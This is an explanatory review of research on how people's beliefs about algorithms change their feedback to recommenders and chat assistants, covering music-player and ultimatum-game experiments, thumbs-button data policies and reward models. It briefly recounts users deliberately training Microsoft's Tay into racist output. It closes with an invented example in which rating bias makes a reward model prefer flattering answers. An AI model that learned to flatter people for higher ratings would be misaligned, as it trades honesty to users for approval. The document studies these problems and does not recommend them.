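*Folk theories of algorithmic recommendations on Spotify* (Siles, Segura-Castillo and colleagues, 2020) describes two main theories among 52 users in Costa Rica, mostly heavy listeners. Some pictured Spotify as a "buddy" who watched them and recommended what similar people enjoyed. Others pictured a machine that improved with training, and one of them deleted unwanted songs to teach streaming services not to suggest similar ones. People who picture a trainable machine have a clear reason to correct it, while those who picture a buddy may see less point if they think their own likes barely affect an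 average. Neither study logged what people pressed, so neither can show whether the two groups behave differently.

### A model with a believed algorithm

Cen and colleagues ran an experiment that did log it. They start with a model in which a listener and a platform meet T times. At each step t, the platform offers an item Z_t and the listener responds with a behaviour B_t, such as playing a song for 50 seconds and pressing "like". The listener's payoff is U(Z_t, B_t). A naive listener maximises the current payoff, while a strategic one maximises the expected total:

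U(Z_1, B_1) + U(Z_2, B_2) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)

The listener's dynamics belief comes from A, the algorithm they *believe* the platform uses. The platform's real algorithm doesn't affect the choice, so the model covers misinformed listeners as well as informed ones. In the cat example, A determines n, and T determines whether there are any later items to care about. If T is 1, there are none, so a strategic listener behaves exactly like a naive one.

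The model is simpler than the signalling game about TikTok because the platform doesn't respond strategically. The model also adds up the payoffs of separate items, so it can't describe someone who enjoys each ballad on its own but not ten in a row.

Cen and colleagues derive two hypotheses from it. If some listeners are strategic, changing what they believe about the algorithm should change their behaviour, and so should changing whether they expect later recommendations. Neither change would affect how a naive listener behaves.

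### Six groups and the same random songs

The researchers recruited 750 people from an online panel and analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extremely unusual ways. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions on a custom player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart. The player chose songs at random from 196 chart songs in 16 genres, so nothing a listener did affected which song played next.

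Only the instructions differed. The researchers told half the participants that they were testing an algorithm that would learn their preferences and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the other half that the goal was to learn what music people in general like, and that the study would end with a survey.

In the warm-up session, everyone was told to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora. Before the second session, a third of participants got the same instructions. Another third read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and the rest read that it would give more weight to dwell time. Within each third, some participants were given a promise and others were not, which made six groups.

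With random songs, there was no feedback loop between clicks and recommendations, so differences between the groups should come from the instructions.

The table shows how each instruction changed behaviour in the second session, with standard errors in brackets. The true effect usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

| Behaviour | "Likes count more" | "Dwell time counts more" | Promise of recommendations |
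|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | +2.9 (0.7) | −3.0 (0.7) | +3.6 (0.7) |
| Skips within five seconds | No clear change | No clear change | +3.0 (0.97) |
| Pausing, going back or moving within a song | No clear change | No clear change | +6.9 (2.6) |
| Average time per song | No clear change | No clear change | About a fifth shorter |
| Variation in time per song | Perhaps smaller | Perhaps larger | Smaller |

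People who read a sentence or two saying that likes count gave an average of 11.7 likes and dislikes, compared with 6.4 for those who read that dwell time counts. In the likes group, 4% of people pressed "like" or "dislike" no more than once, compared with 15% in the group without a description and 23% in the dwell-time group.

The promise of recommendations didn't reduce the share of people who hardly rated anything, but 17% of those who expected recommendations gave more than 20 likes and dislikes, compared with 6% of the others.

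The evidence on dwell time is weaker. Listeners trying to steer an algorithm that tracks dwell time would stay longer on songs they liked and leave ones they disliked sooner, which would increase the variation in dwell time between songs. This variation rose in the dwell-time group and fell in the likes group, but neither change was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes (p = 0.06 for both).

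These results contradict the exogeneity assumption. Both groups heard songs from the same random pool. But an engineer who saw only the logs, and thought the two groups had used different recommenders, would conclude from listening time that the group given the promise had got worse songs. That group would also look more engaged, because it gave more ratings.

### A prediction that failed

The model also implies that the descriptions should matter more to people who expect recommendations. Suppose pressing "like" has no value in itself and each later song it brings is worth 0.1. A listener who expects recommendations will then press 62% of the time if they think a like brings five songs, and 52% if they think it brings one, by the logistic rule from the first section. A listener who expects no recommendations will press 50% of the time, whatever they have read about likes.

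Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this pattern, which they call surprising. In their regression, reading that likes count raised the number of ratings by an estimated 34% among people who expected recommendations and 41% among those who did not. Reading that dwell time counts lowered the number of ratings by about 30% in both groups. The estimates are too imprecise to exclude a modest difference between the groups, but it is hard to believe that the descriptions had no effect on people who were not promised recommendations.

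Cen and colleagues suggest that people implicitly believe likes influence algorithms more than dwell time does, and therefore press more buttons whenever recommendations are at stake. This may explain why the promise of recommendations increased ratings even in the dwell-time group. It doesn't explain why the descriptions affected people who had no recommendations to gain. It also fits poorly with Ridley's interviews with a small group of Spotify users, who rated what they listened to as very important more often than they did the heart button.

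Habit is one possible explanation, since people who steer Spotify every day may do the same on an unfamiliar player. Others may have wanted their tastes to count in a study of what the public likes. In both cases their feedback depended on how they thought it would be used, which would still be a problem for a system trying to learn their preferences. But only the effect of the promise is direct evidence that people changed their behaviour to improve their own recommendations.

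### Were participants just being helpful?

Participants may also have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, which psychologists call *experimenter demand*. Telling participants that the algorithm pays attention to likes can sound like a request for likes. Cen and colleagues argue that demand can't be the main cause of their results, but some of their arguments are stronger than others.

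Cen and colleagues point out that the dwell-time group cut its likes and dislikes, although its instructions didn't mention them. This is hard to explain if people simply did more of whatever the researchers mentioned, especially since the group's average dwell time hardly changed. But "more attention to dwell time" suggests less attention to buttons, and a helpful participant might stop pressing buttons that the researchers no longer seemed to need. They also cite the change in dwell-time variation in the likes group, but this adds little because it was not significant after correction.

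Their argument is stronger for the promise of recommendations. Each participant saw only one version of the study's purpose and couldn't easily guess what was being compared. The promise also increased pausing and moving within songs, which no instruction mentioned. But people who were promised recommendations had read that the researchers were testing an algorithm that learns from behaviour, and someone trying to be a good test subject might give it plenty of behaviour to learn from.

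The difference by age is less convincing. The promise led people under 35 to make 5.6 more fast skips and older people to make 1.3 more. Cen and colleagues think demand effects would be unlikely to produce such a difference, but younger and older people could easily have different ideas about how to help.

Spotify use may be a better clue. Among people who used Spotify or similar services more than once a week, the promise added 4.7 likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 among the rest (p = 0.03 for the difference). Frequent listeners have more to gain from good recommendations, but no obvious reason to be more eager to please researchers. This comparison needs repeating, because it replaced one based on TikTok use after the survey left out the TikTok question by mistake. Demand probably contributed to the effects of the descriptions, but it seems unlikely to explain the promise's whole effect.

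### More feedback or better feedback

The experiment can't show whether strategic listeners gave the player more or less accurate information about their tastes. Cen and colleagues did not estimate anyone's preferences, and their main measure adds likes and dislikes together. That total rises whether a listener gives more complete feedback, by pressing "like" on all the songs they enjoy instead of the usual half, or false feedback, by pressing "like" on songs they hate.

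Some participants rated songs to influence what the player would choose next. One hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up because they loved punk and wanted to hear similar bands. The thumbs-up accurately reflected their taste in genre but not their opinion of the song. Similarly, some Facebook users' likes reflected how they felt about a friend more than what they thought of the friend's photo.

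The sessions were also artificial, because people used an unfamiliar player for ten minutes and read about its algorithm instead of forming a theory of it over months of use. The results are averages, so they don't show how many people changed their behaviour.

### What people report doing elsewhere

Cen and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. About 47% clearly described acting strategically on real platforms, 28% described no such behavior, and the other answers were unclear. To stay unpredictable, one person clicked "like" on YouTube videos they didn't enjoy and "dislike" on ones they did, and sometimes left the room with a video playing. Others kept several accounts or used private browsing. One searched for products on Google to get ads for them.

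The 47% figure is uncertain. The question included examples of strategization, which may have prompted some answers. ChatGPT classified the replies in ten separate sessions, and the reported standard deviation of 19 percentage points suggests that its classifications varied a lot between sessions.

People may also fail to notice their own strategies. Participants who said they had not changed their behaviour between sessions still responded to the descriptions, giving about two more ratings on average if they read that likes count and about three fewer if they read that dwell time counts. Surveys may therefore miss some strategic behaviour while exaggerating how much people strategize deliberately.

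*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports similar figures from a later survey of 591 people, who answered questions about TikTok, Netflix or both. Among TikTok users, 53% said they used thumbs or similar buttons to get more or less of something, as did 54% of Netflix users. On TikTok, 51% said they scrolled past unwanted content faster than they otherwise would or changed how they interacted with other content, compared with 31% on Netflix. One of the researchers had also worked on the music-player experiment, so this is not a fully independent check, and it again relies on what people say they do.

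The same survey gives a reason not to use AI models to measure strategization. Peng and colleagues gave a language model each participant's answers to earlier questions and asked it to reply as that person. The model's replies indicated strategic use of buttons in 78% of cases for TikTok and 99.5% for Netflix. A company that tested a recommender on such simulated users would expect far more steering than people report.

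Some people use their feedback to influence what other users see. Of the 100 users of recommendation platforms surveyed in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025), 32 had interacted with something, or avoided it, for this reason. The researchers also simulated such a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where readers record and review books. They altered the records as if 80% of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books had each added a book by one of ten neglected authors. A recommender trained on these records made better suggestions to the readers with niche tastes whom the campaign was meant to help, and its overall accuracy barely fell. At least in simulation, feedback that misstates one person's taste can help a system that learns preferences serve someone else.

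Cen and colleagues called for field experiments on real platforms, but no one seems to have published a direct replication as of late 2026. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large field experiment on one of China's biggest short-video platforms, in which the recommender showed people celebrities' reminders to go to sleep. That experiment changed what people saw rather than what they believed about the algorithm, so it doesn't test the same idea.

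### Teaching listeners how a recommender works

The player used by Cen and colleagues ignored feedback during the sessions, so they couldn't test whether accurate beliefs help people get better music. An earlier experiment, *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012), was able to test this because it used a working recommender. The researchers built an internet radio service called AuPair and gave it to 62 people aged 18 to 35 for five days. Listeners started a station by naming an artist. They could then rate songs, explain what was wrong with one (such as "too mellow"), give the station words to prefer or avoid, or exclude music from whole decades.

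Everyone got a 15-minute lesson on how to use the controls. Thirty of them, chosen at random, also got 15 minutes on how the recommender worked. They learned how it judged two artists to be similar, where it got the words describing them, and which audio features it extracted. A listener who understood this could work out, for example, that an unusual word such as "Merseybeat" steers a station more precisely than "oldies".

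The researchers tested understanding on the first and last days with six multiple-choice questions. Each question gave a goal, such as hearing more artists similar to the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. A right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as −1, multiplied by a confidence score from 1 to 4 that depended on how many options the person could rule out. Total scores could range from −24 to 24. Someone with four right answers at confidence 4 and two wrong ones at confidence 1 would score 4 × 4 − 2 × 1 = 14.

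The group given the extra lesson scored higher on both days. Five days of use did not significantly improve either group's understanding, but the untaught listeners' average confidence in theirs rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, about the same as the taught group's final 5.3. If people on real platforms learn in the same way, long experience of a feed may make them more confident in their theories about it without making those theories more accurate.

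Better understanding did not clearly make people more satisfied with their playlists. Neither the extra lesson (p = 0.129) nor the final test score (p = 0.272) significantly predicted satisfaction, and the direction of the difference suggests that the group without the extra lesson may have been slightly more satisfied. With about 30 people in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

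Kulesza and colleagues put more weight on how much each person's score improved between the first day and the last. People who improved more were more likely to feel that adjusting the station had been worth the effort (p = 0.041). Among taught listeners, they also made more adjustments and checks (a correlation of 0.39), but the untaught group showed no such link. People who improved more also spent less time with the player. The researchers interpret this as efficiency, although people who spend less time with a radio station may simply like it less. The link between improvement and satisfaction just missed significance (p = 0.053), so the researchers go too far in the abstract when they write that these people were significantly more likely to get the recommender working to their satisfaction.

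The researchers randomly assigned the extra lesson, but they couldn't control whose understanding improved. Listeners who adjusted a station often may have learned from doing so, rather than adjusting it more because they understood it. Kulesza and colleagues reject this explanation because the untaught listeners showed no such link. But with groups this small, correlations of 0.39 and 0.01 are not significantly different.

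Cen and colleagues give fairly good evidence that beliefs about an algorithm change feedback, while Kulesza and colleagues give only weak evidence that more accurate beliefs improve it. The two results are compatible, because a listener can learn exactly how to ask for a kind of music and still be disappointed if the service doesn't have it. One participant called AuPair excellent but added, "I need more music." AuPair had songs by about 5,300 artists, compared with more than 80,000 on Pandora.

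## The ultimatum-game experiments: people who knew they were training an AI

When listeners on the custom music player expected recommendations, they gave more ratings, presumably to get better songs for themselves. People may also change their feedback to teach a system how to treat others, even when doing so leaves them worse off. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis used a bargaining game to study this. According to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, Treiman began thinking about the subject while scrolling social media, where she swipes past some videos quickly so the algorithm will show her fewer like them.

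### Why refusing an offer costs money

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. Both get the proposed amounts if the responder accepts, and nothing if the responder refuses. Refusing $2 out of $10 costs the responder $2, so someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

Responders nearly always accept fair offers but often refuse offers of less than 40% of the total, according to *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*. In a brain-imaging study, *The human dorsal anterior cingulate facilitates acceptance of unfair offers*, 63 people refused 44% of the offers that gave them less than the proposer and about 3% of the others. One prominent explanation is that anger makes people willing to give up money to punish a stingy proposer.

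### The 2023 experiments

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested whether people refuse offers more often when they think an AI will learn from their choices. Participants recruited online played 24 rounds as the responder. Half the offers came from an AI and half from other people. The offers ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10, and the researchers classed anything up to $3 as unfair.

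The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that their responses would train an AI. A webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" reminded them of this in every round. The control groups were not told about any training.

The paper charts acceptance rates without giving percentages, so the effect size in the table is an estimate from the test statistics. It is in standard deviations, a measure of how much participants differed from one another.

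| Group | People | Who would meet the trained AI | Extra refusals of $1–$3 offers, compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, training (103 controls) | 110 | The participant | About 0.4 standard deviations |
| Second experiment, training for self (101 controls) | 127 | The participant | About 0.6 |
| Second experiment, training for others | 107 | Other participants only | About 0.7 |

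All three differences were statistically significant. The two training groups in the second experiment did not differ clearly from each other (p = 0.69). Unlike in the first experiment, they also refused more of the supposedly fair offers than the control group did, mainly those of $4.

Participants had very little money at stake. Their bonus was 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so refusing $2 cost them ten cents if that round was chosen. If each amount appeared equally often, someone who refused all twelve unfair offers gave up five cents on average. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher, so the result may not hold for larger sums.

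People who expected to meet the AI could have had a selfish reason to refuse. The researchers promised a bonus of 15% in the follow-up session, so an offer of $5 instead of $2 would be worth another 45 cents if that round counted. This reason can't explain the refusals by people training an AI that only others would meet. But they may have hoped that other participants would return the favour by training their AIs to be fair.

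Participants showed no clear difference in how they responded to offers from an AI and from a person, although most earlier studies had found that people accept more unfair offers from computers. Treiman and colleagues showed human proposers only as anonymous silhouettes, so their offers may not have provoked much anger. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) also found that the lowest offer people would accept was almost the same from an AI (4.17 on average) as from a human (4.12).

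### What the AI would learn from a refusal

The researchers didn't tell participants how the AI would learn. Someone who refuses a low offer in order to teach the AI fairness must believe that refusals lead to better offers later. This is a dynamics belief, and whether it is true depends on the AI's goal.

Suppose the AI tries to earn as much as it can, and everyone accepts an even split. Offering $5 then always earns it $5. Offering $2 earns it $8 when the responder accepts, so the low offer earns more on average if fewer than three in eight responders refuse it. The refusal rates in this table are invented.

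| | 30% refuse $2 | 45% refuse $2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's average earnings from offering $2 | $5.60 | $4.40 |
| AI's average earnings from offering $5 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Better offer for the AI | $2 | $5 |

If people refuse 30% of offers in ordinary play and 45% when they think they are training an AI, the extra refusals will teach the AI to offer an even split.

Treiman and colleagues note that participants could also have imagined an AI that tried to minimise *their* earnings. A responder who refuses $2 gets nothing, so this AI would learn to keep making offers that people refuse. Anyone who refused in the hope of making the AI fairer would be giving misinformed feedback.

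### Two or three days later

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five experiments with the same game, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU Arts & Sciences' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People who thought they were training an AI proposer again pushed for fair offers, whether or not they could benefit directly. The 2023 paper left out the results of its follow-up session, so its two experiments may be among these five, and the two papers may not provide seven independent tests.

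The researchers also tested whether the webcam icon had made people play fairly by making them feel watched. When they removed it, people training the AI still gave up money, so the icon is an unlikely explanation. However, participants still knew that someone would use their choices.

According to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, the researchers also ran a version in which they told people that nobody in the study would meet the AI they trained. The results were very similar. These participants may still have cared about people outside the study, or about fair AI in general. But if refusals depended mainly on who would benefit, people should have refused less often when nobody in the study would benefit.

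When participants returned after two or three days, the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one in the first session still played as they had before. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become habitual.

A game that took about five minutes may have been too short to form a habit. People may have remembered their earlier choices and wanted to be consistent. They may also have doubted the researchers' assurance, or come to find a $3 offer less acceptable. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* describes an experiment in which people responded to unfair offers before and after learning another person's preferences. As its title indicates, a dislike of unequal splits can be taught. If something similar happened to the people training an AI, their later refusals reflected a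 new preference rather than a habit. In either case, telling people that learning has stopped may not restore their earlier behaviour, which is a problem for any no-learning condition that comes after training.

### Training an AI to answer offers

In the experiments with an AI proposer, people who expected to meet the AI had both fairness and long-term self-interest as reasons to refuse low offers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, separated these motives by having people train an AI *responder* that would later answer proposals from the participants themselves or from others.

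| | Training an AI proposer | Training an AI responder |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of refusing $2 now | $2 | $2 |
| What refusals would probably teach the AI | To offer more | To refuse low offers |
| Effect on a trainer who meets it later | Better offers | Has to offer more |

Across three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers, even though accepting every low offer would have earned them the most. They would have taken the money and taught the AI responder to accept low offers from them later. The researchers suggest that people training an AI rely more on intuition, shaped by social norms, than on deliberation.

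The result is good evidence that people weren't simply maximising their own earnings, but weaker evidence that they weren't deliberating. Someone can think carefully, realise that refusing will cost them money in both sessions, and still decide that an AI shouldn't learn to accept unfair treatment.

### Which behaviour shows the preference?

The choice model from the first section can represent someone who refuses an offer in order to teach an AI. Suppose a responder assigns refusing $2 an immediate value of −0.5, but believes that refusing will lead to five fairer offers to strangers, each worth 0.2 to the responder. V is then −0.5 + 5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the chance of refusing is 62%, compared with 38% when nobody is learning from the choice. This responder would rather have $2 than nothing, but also cares how an AI treats other people. A preference learner that ignored the teaching motive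 would wrongly infer that the responder prefers nothing to $2.

On this reading, the way people ordinarily play is the better guide to what they want for themselves, and believing that their refusals train an AI distorts how they play. In a St. Louis Post-Dispatch article republished by GovTech, Treiman gave the example of drivers who take extra care because they are training a self-driving car. A car that learned only from their most careful driving might be more dangerous in a city like St. Louis, where people often run short yellow lights, because it would not have learned how people normally drive.

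But ordinary play may hide a concern for fairness. Refusing one low offer in private does almost nothing for anyone else, so even someone who cares a great deal about fair treatment may take the money. Training the AI lets that person affect many later offers. Similarly, someone may vote for a tax to pay for street lighting but never send the council a donation, and it would be odd to treat the missing donation as their real preference and the vote as a distortion.

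That defence requires people to have been thinking about what the AI would do, and there is some reason to doubt this. The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives. Kool told WashU Arts & Sciences that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences, and that the experiment might have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. If so, they weren't strategic users in the sense used so far, because they weren't basing their choices on a prediction of the AI's later output. The word "train" may have acted more as a reminder to behave properly.

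Which record is more useful depends on the AI's purpose. In the invented example with the AI proposer, suppose a company deploys the AI among people who refuse $2 only 30% of the time. The AI learned from people who refused more often, so it offers $5 and earns an average of 60 cents less per round than it would by offering $2. Responders get $5 each instead of an average of $1.40. The training data overstated how often these people would refuse $2, though they may have accurately reflected how people thought an AI should behave. Treiman and colleagues describe such changes in behaviour as bias, which assumes that the proper standard is how people behave when they aren't training an AI.

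People who train an AI may teach it bad norms, and they may disagree about what is fair. Treiman and colleagues point out that people disagree about whether waiting time, age or urgency should count most in allocating kidneys. They also cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter conversations in 2016. Users deliberately trained it to produce racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft had to shut it down within 16 hours.

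### People who read the notice and people who don't

In the early experiments, researchers told everyone in the training groups about the training. On ordinary websites, that information usually appears in a notice that people can ignore. Treiman, Ho and Kool (*Opting In?*, 2026) tested what happens when people can choose whether to take part in training and whether to read how their choices will train an AI for future participants.

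Most people agreed to the training, and most didn't read the details. Those who agreed without reading played much like people who knew nothing about it, while those who read the details rejected unfair offers more often. In a second experiment, people spent about as long on longer notices as on brief ones, and both changed their behaviour by about the same amount.

The result suggests that knowing about training has little effect unless people read the explanation. But people chose whether to read it, and those who did may already have cared more about fairness. Requiring a random half of participants to read it would be a better test. In *Experimental validation of how information influences individual behavior*, online shoppers also kept revealing private information after researchers told them that an AI could learn about them. They became more guarded when they had an explainable AI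 or a privacy app, even when disclosure didn't affect their earnings.

If ordinary users respond similarly, norm teaching will probably affect a minority of the feedback companies collect from them. Even a small minority can make the data hard to interpret. Suppose informed people refuse a low offer 60% of the time and uninformed people 40% of the time. If one person in five is informed, the overall refusal rate is 44%. If a clearer notice raises the informed share to half, the rate rises to 50%, and a company that didn't record who had read the notice could mistake the increase for a change in taste.

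People paid to rate AI answers are closer to the experimental training groups because they generally know that their work trains AI, though they may not know which system will learn from a rating or how. A rater who laughs at a cruel joke might still mark it down because they think an AI shouldn't tell it. Players in the game gave up money when they refused an offer, but the rater gives up nothing by marking the joke down, so the urge to teach could have more influence on ratings than it did in the game. But raters usually have instructions to follow and may lose work if they ignore them, which limits how far they can apply their own norms. None of the experiments tested raters, so the size of the effect on their judgements is unknown.

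Some people would rather not train an AI. Interviewees in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) described many contributors who don't know that AI companies use their data and would refuse if they did. One interviewee realised that her public research blogs had probably become training data without her having a say. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) note in *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* that creators can also restrict access to their existing work, make different work, or stop making it. Clearer disclosure could therefore change who supplies the data as well as how they behave.

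Treiman, Ho and Kool ran all the ultimatum-game experiments on AI training described here. Their 2026 work extends their earlier results, but no independent group seems to have published a direct replication.

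## Chat assistants: what people think the thumbs buttons do

Researchers told players in the ultimatum game that their choices would train an AI. People who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can also help train one by pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, but they seldom learn what a press does. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features, 32 of which let users give feedback. Most gave no indication of what would happen to the feedback, such as whether it would help retrain the model for everyone or only adjust results for the person who gave it.

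Someone who presses thumbs-down might expect the assistant to redo the answer, adapt to them in later chats, or improve for everyone once the company retrains it. They might also expect nothing to happen.

### What a rating does

The table compares these expectations with three companies' accounts of how they use data: OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*.

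| Expected result of a thumbs-down | What the companies' accounts support |
|---|---|
| The assistant redoes this answer | No company mentions this |
| My assistant adapts to me | Unlikely for Claude, possible for Gemini, not mentioned for ChatGPT |
| The company retrains the model for everyone | Possible for all three |
| Nothing happens | Possibly true of the model, but the company may keep and use the conversation |

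Anthropic removes the user's ID from feedback before using it and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. Someone who marks down every long answer therefore shouldn't expect Claude to be briefer with them next week because of those ratings. Google saves feedback along with other activity when the "Keep Activity" setting is on, and may use that activity to personalize Gemini. Google doesn't specify whether it uses thumbs-down ratings for this purpose.

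A rating can also override a privacy choice. ChatGPT users can opt out of training, but if they then rate an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. When the Keep Activity setting is off, Google normally keeps chats for 72 hours and doesn't use them to improve its models. If the user sends feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of their chats, has people review the material and keeps it for up to three years. So someone who reports a bad recipe could also send Google a medical question they asked that morning.

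When a user rates a response, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Wheeler (2025) notes in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that Anthropic may still process conversations reported through feedback after a user has opted out.

Some users have noticed a connection between the buttons and training but aren't sure what it is. In the OpenAI forum thread *Thumbs up/down appear = Conversation used for training?*, o.auth described switching from a team account without thumbs buttons to a personal account that had them. The user had turned training off and worried that the buttons meant it was happening anyway. In ChatGPT, users who have opted out can still see the buttons, and a conversation becomes available for training when they press one. But the same inference would be sound in OpenAI's Playground, a testing page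 for developers, which shows a thumbs-down button only if the organisation has enabled feedback sharing.

### Who rates answers, and why

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 for *Constraining Participation*. About 76% had pressed a thumbs button, 63% had compared a regenerated answer with the original, and 29% had written a comment. Just over half of those who used the thumbs buttons did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. The researchers had looked for users who gave feedback, so the rates are a poor guide to ChatGPT users in general.

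The researchers asked the 152 people who had written comments why they wrote them. Each person could choose several motives and then pick a main one, which counted for more. "To contribute to AI development" scored 159, compared with 94 for commenting on their own use of ChatGPT, 74 for reporting bugs, 73 for suggesting features and 32 for raising social or ethical concerns.

Many of these people apparently expected their comments to help improve the model for everyone. The survey can't show how many expected ChatGPT to adapt to them personally, because that wasn't among the listed motives.

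Only 29% of them agreed that the company had addressed their reasons for commenting, while 24% disagreed and 47% neither agreed nor disagreed. Only 17 of the 152 had received any follow-up. The uncertainty didn't seem to discourage people, since 79% of all respondents said they were likely to give feedback in future.

Among 78 people who had given no feedback through ChatGPT and explained why, 27 hadn't known they could and 21 lacked the time or interest. Doubt that feedback works explained very little in this small group, since only one person was dissatisfied with ChatGPT but thought feedback wouldn't improve it.

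People who do notice the buttons may still disagree about what they are rating. Frik and colleagues asked 13 eBay users to report imaginary problems with the site's AI features, using a prototype feedback form. Some thought the thumbs rated the answer just given, while others thought they rated the whole feature. Several looked for another way to report problems that seemed serious, especially if they thought the thumbs were only for voting. A company that counted thumbs-down ratings could therefore underestimate serious harms.

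### Why corrections are rare and vague

Users can also type their feedback. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations that found feedback in only about 4% of them, much of it as vague as "wrong". To find out why, they interviewed 16 people, 11 of whom had used assistants for complex work.

They describe four barriers. The assistant loses track of the goal, and the user gives up or starts again. The user can't easily check whether an answer is right or whether a correction worked. The user struggles to put the problem into words, and the assistant doesn't ask. The assistant does too much or too little, and the user replies only with something like "try again".

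Some users stay silent because of what they believe about how the assistant responds to correction. One participant said that after learning that a task took seven prompts to get right, they probably wouldn't try any more. That belief may well have been accurate. Others knew what they wanted but, as one put it, couldn't "phrase it so the model understands", and correcting their beliefs about what feedback does wouldn't solve that problem.

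In a second study, 20 people did one writing task with ChatGPT and another with FeedbackGPT, an interface that let them comment on particular passages and could ask them to clarify vague complaints. They gave more frequent and more useful feedback with FeedbackGPT, although the researchers had not altered the underlying model. This suggests that effort is a large part of the problem. But FeedbackGPT also let people compare versions of an answer and ask how it had interpreted their feedback, so it may have changed their beliefs too.

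Estimates of how rare feedback is depend on what researchers count. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations by hand for *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, counting rephrased requests and requests for missing information as feedback. They found feedback in more than half of users' messages in the later parts of long conversations. Their automatic detector missed about two-thirds of the feedback in these conversations, so low counts from software may partly reflect missed feedback.

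### Who knows that chats train models

In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026, 53% didn't know, or weren't sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and used the results to promote its own chatbot service, Duck.ai, so it had an interest in finding people uninformed and worried. The sample also included people who don't use chatbots. Still, the figure makes it unlikely that most users know the narrower fact that a rating can allow a conversation to be used for training even after they have opted out.

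After reading about companies training AI on their conversations, 58% were uncomfortable with the practice. About a third of the AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from a friend, relative, colleague or doctor. If people who confide in chatbots this way learned what a thumbs-down sends, they might stop rating those conversations, even when the answers were bad. They would be right about what the button sends, but the company would lose feedback on health and personal problems, where bad answers can do the most harm.

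### Telling people that a system will learn from them

Few experiments have changed only what people believe their feedback does to an AI system. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports one, with 107 crowd workers and a program that was supposed to detect faces in photographs. The researchers told some participants that the program would update from their feedback after each of three rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds while it supposedly did so. They told the others that their responses would go to researchers for quality control.

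Within each group, some people only marked each result right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes drawn around faces. The program never actually changed, and it was right 80% of the time in every round.

Telling people about updates did not significantly change how accurate they thought the program was, how much they thought it had changed or how much they trusted it. The message may have been too weak, since people who received it rated the statement "The system correctly uses my feedback" 4.7 out of 7 on average, only slightly above neutral. The type of feedback mattered more. People who corrected the boxes had a more negative view of how the program had changed.

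Unlike the music-player experiment, this one doesn't show whether people *give* different feedback when they expect a system to learn. The researchers didn't measure this, and participants had little freedom to vary their answers, because a photograph either contains a face or doesn't. The researchers also excluded people who made too many mistakes.

Two further experiments, with 144 crowd workers and 94 computing students, used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Here only the people who gave feedback heard that the program would update, so the effect of hearing this can't be separated from the effect of giving feedback. But participants in all groups, including those who gave no feedback and heard nothing about updates, thought the program became more accurate, although its accuracy stayed at 80%.

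The researchers varied the order of the passages in the last experiment, so the later passages weren't simply easier. People apparently grew more comfortable with the program's judgements and mistook this for improvement in the program. Someone who rates a chatbot's answers for a week could easily make the same mistake and conclude that the ratings were improving the answers.

### How ratings become a reward

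Developers train an assistant to produce answers that score well with a *reward model*, the model they fit to people's ratings. In a common version, the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This applies the logistic rule from the first section to two answers. For thumbs ratings of single answers, a simple equivalent is to set the score r so that 1 / (1 + e^(−r)) matches the share of positive ratings.

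The reward model learns only from answers that someone rated. This can bias it even if every rating is sincere and every rater knows what the buttons do. In the invented example below, frank answers please more people, but people who enjoy flattery are more likely to press a button.

| | Frank answers | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Users who are pleased | 70% | 60% |
| Pleased users who rate | 2% | 6% |
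| Displeased users who rate | 4% | 4% |
| Ratings from 10,000 answers | 140 up, 120 down | 360 up, 160 down |
| Share of ratings that are positive | 54% | 69% |
| Score | 0.15 | 0.81 |

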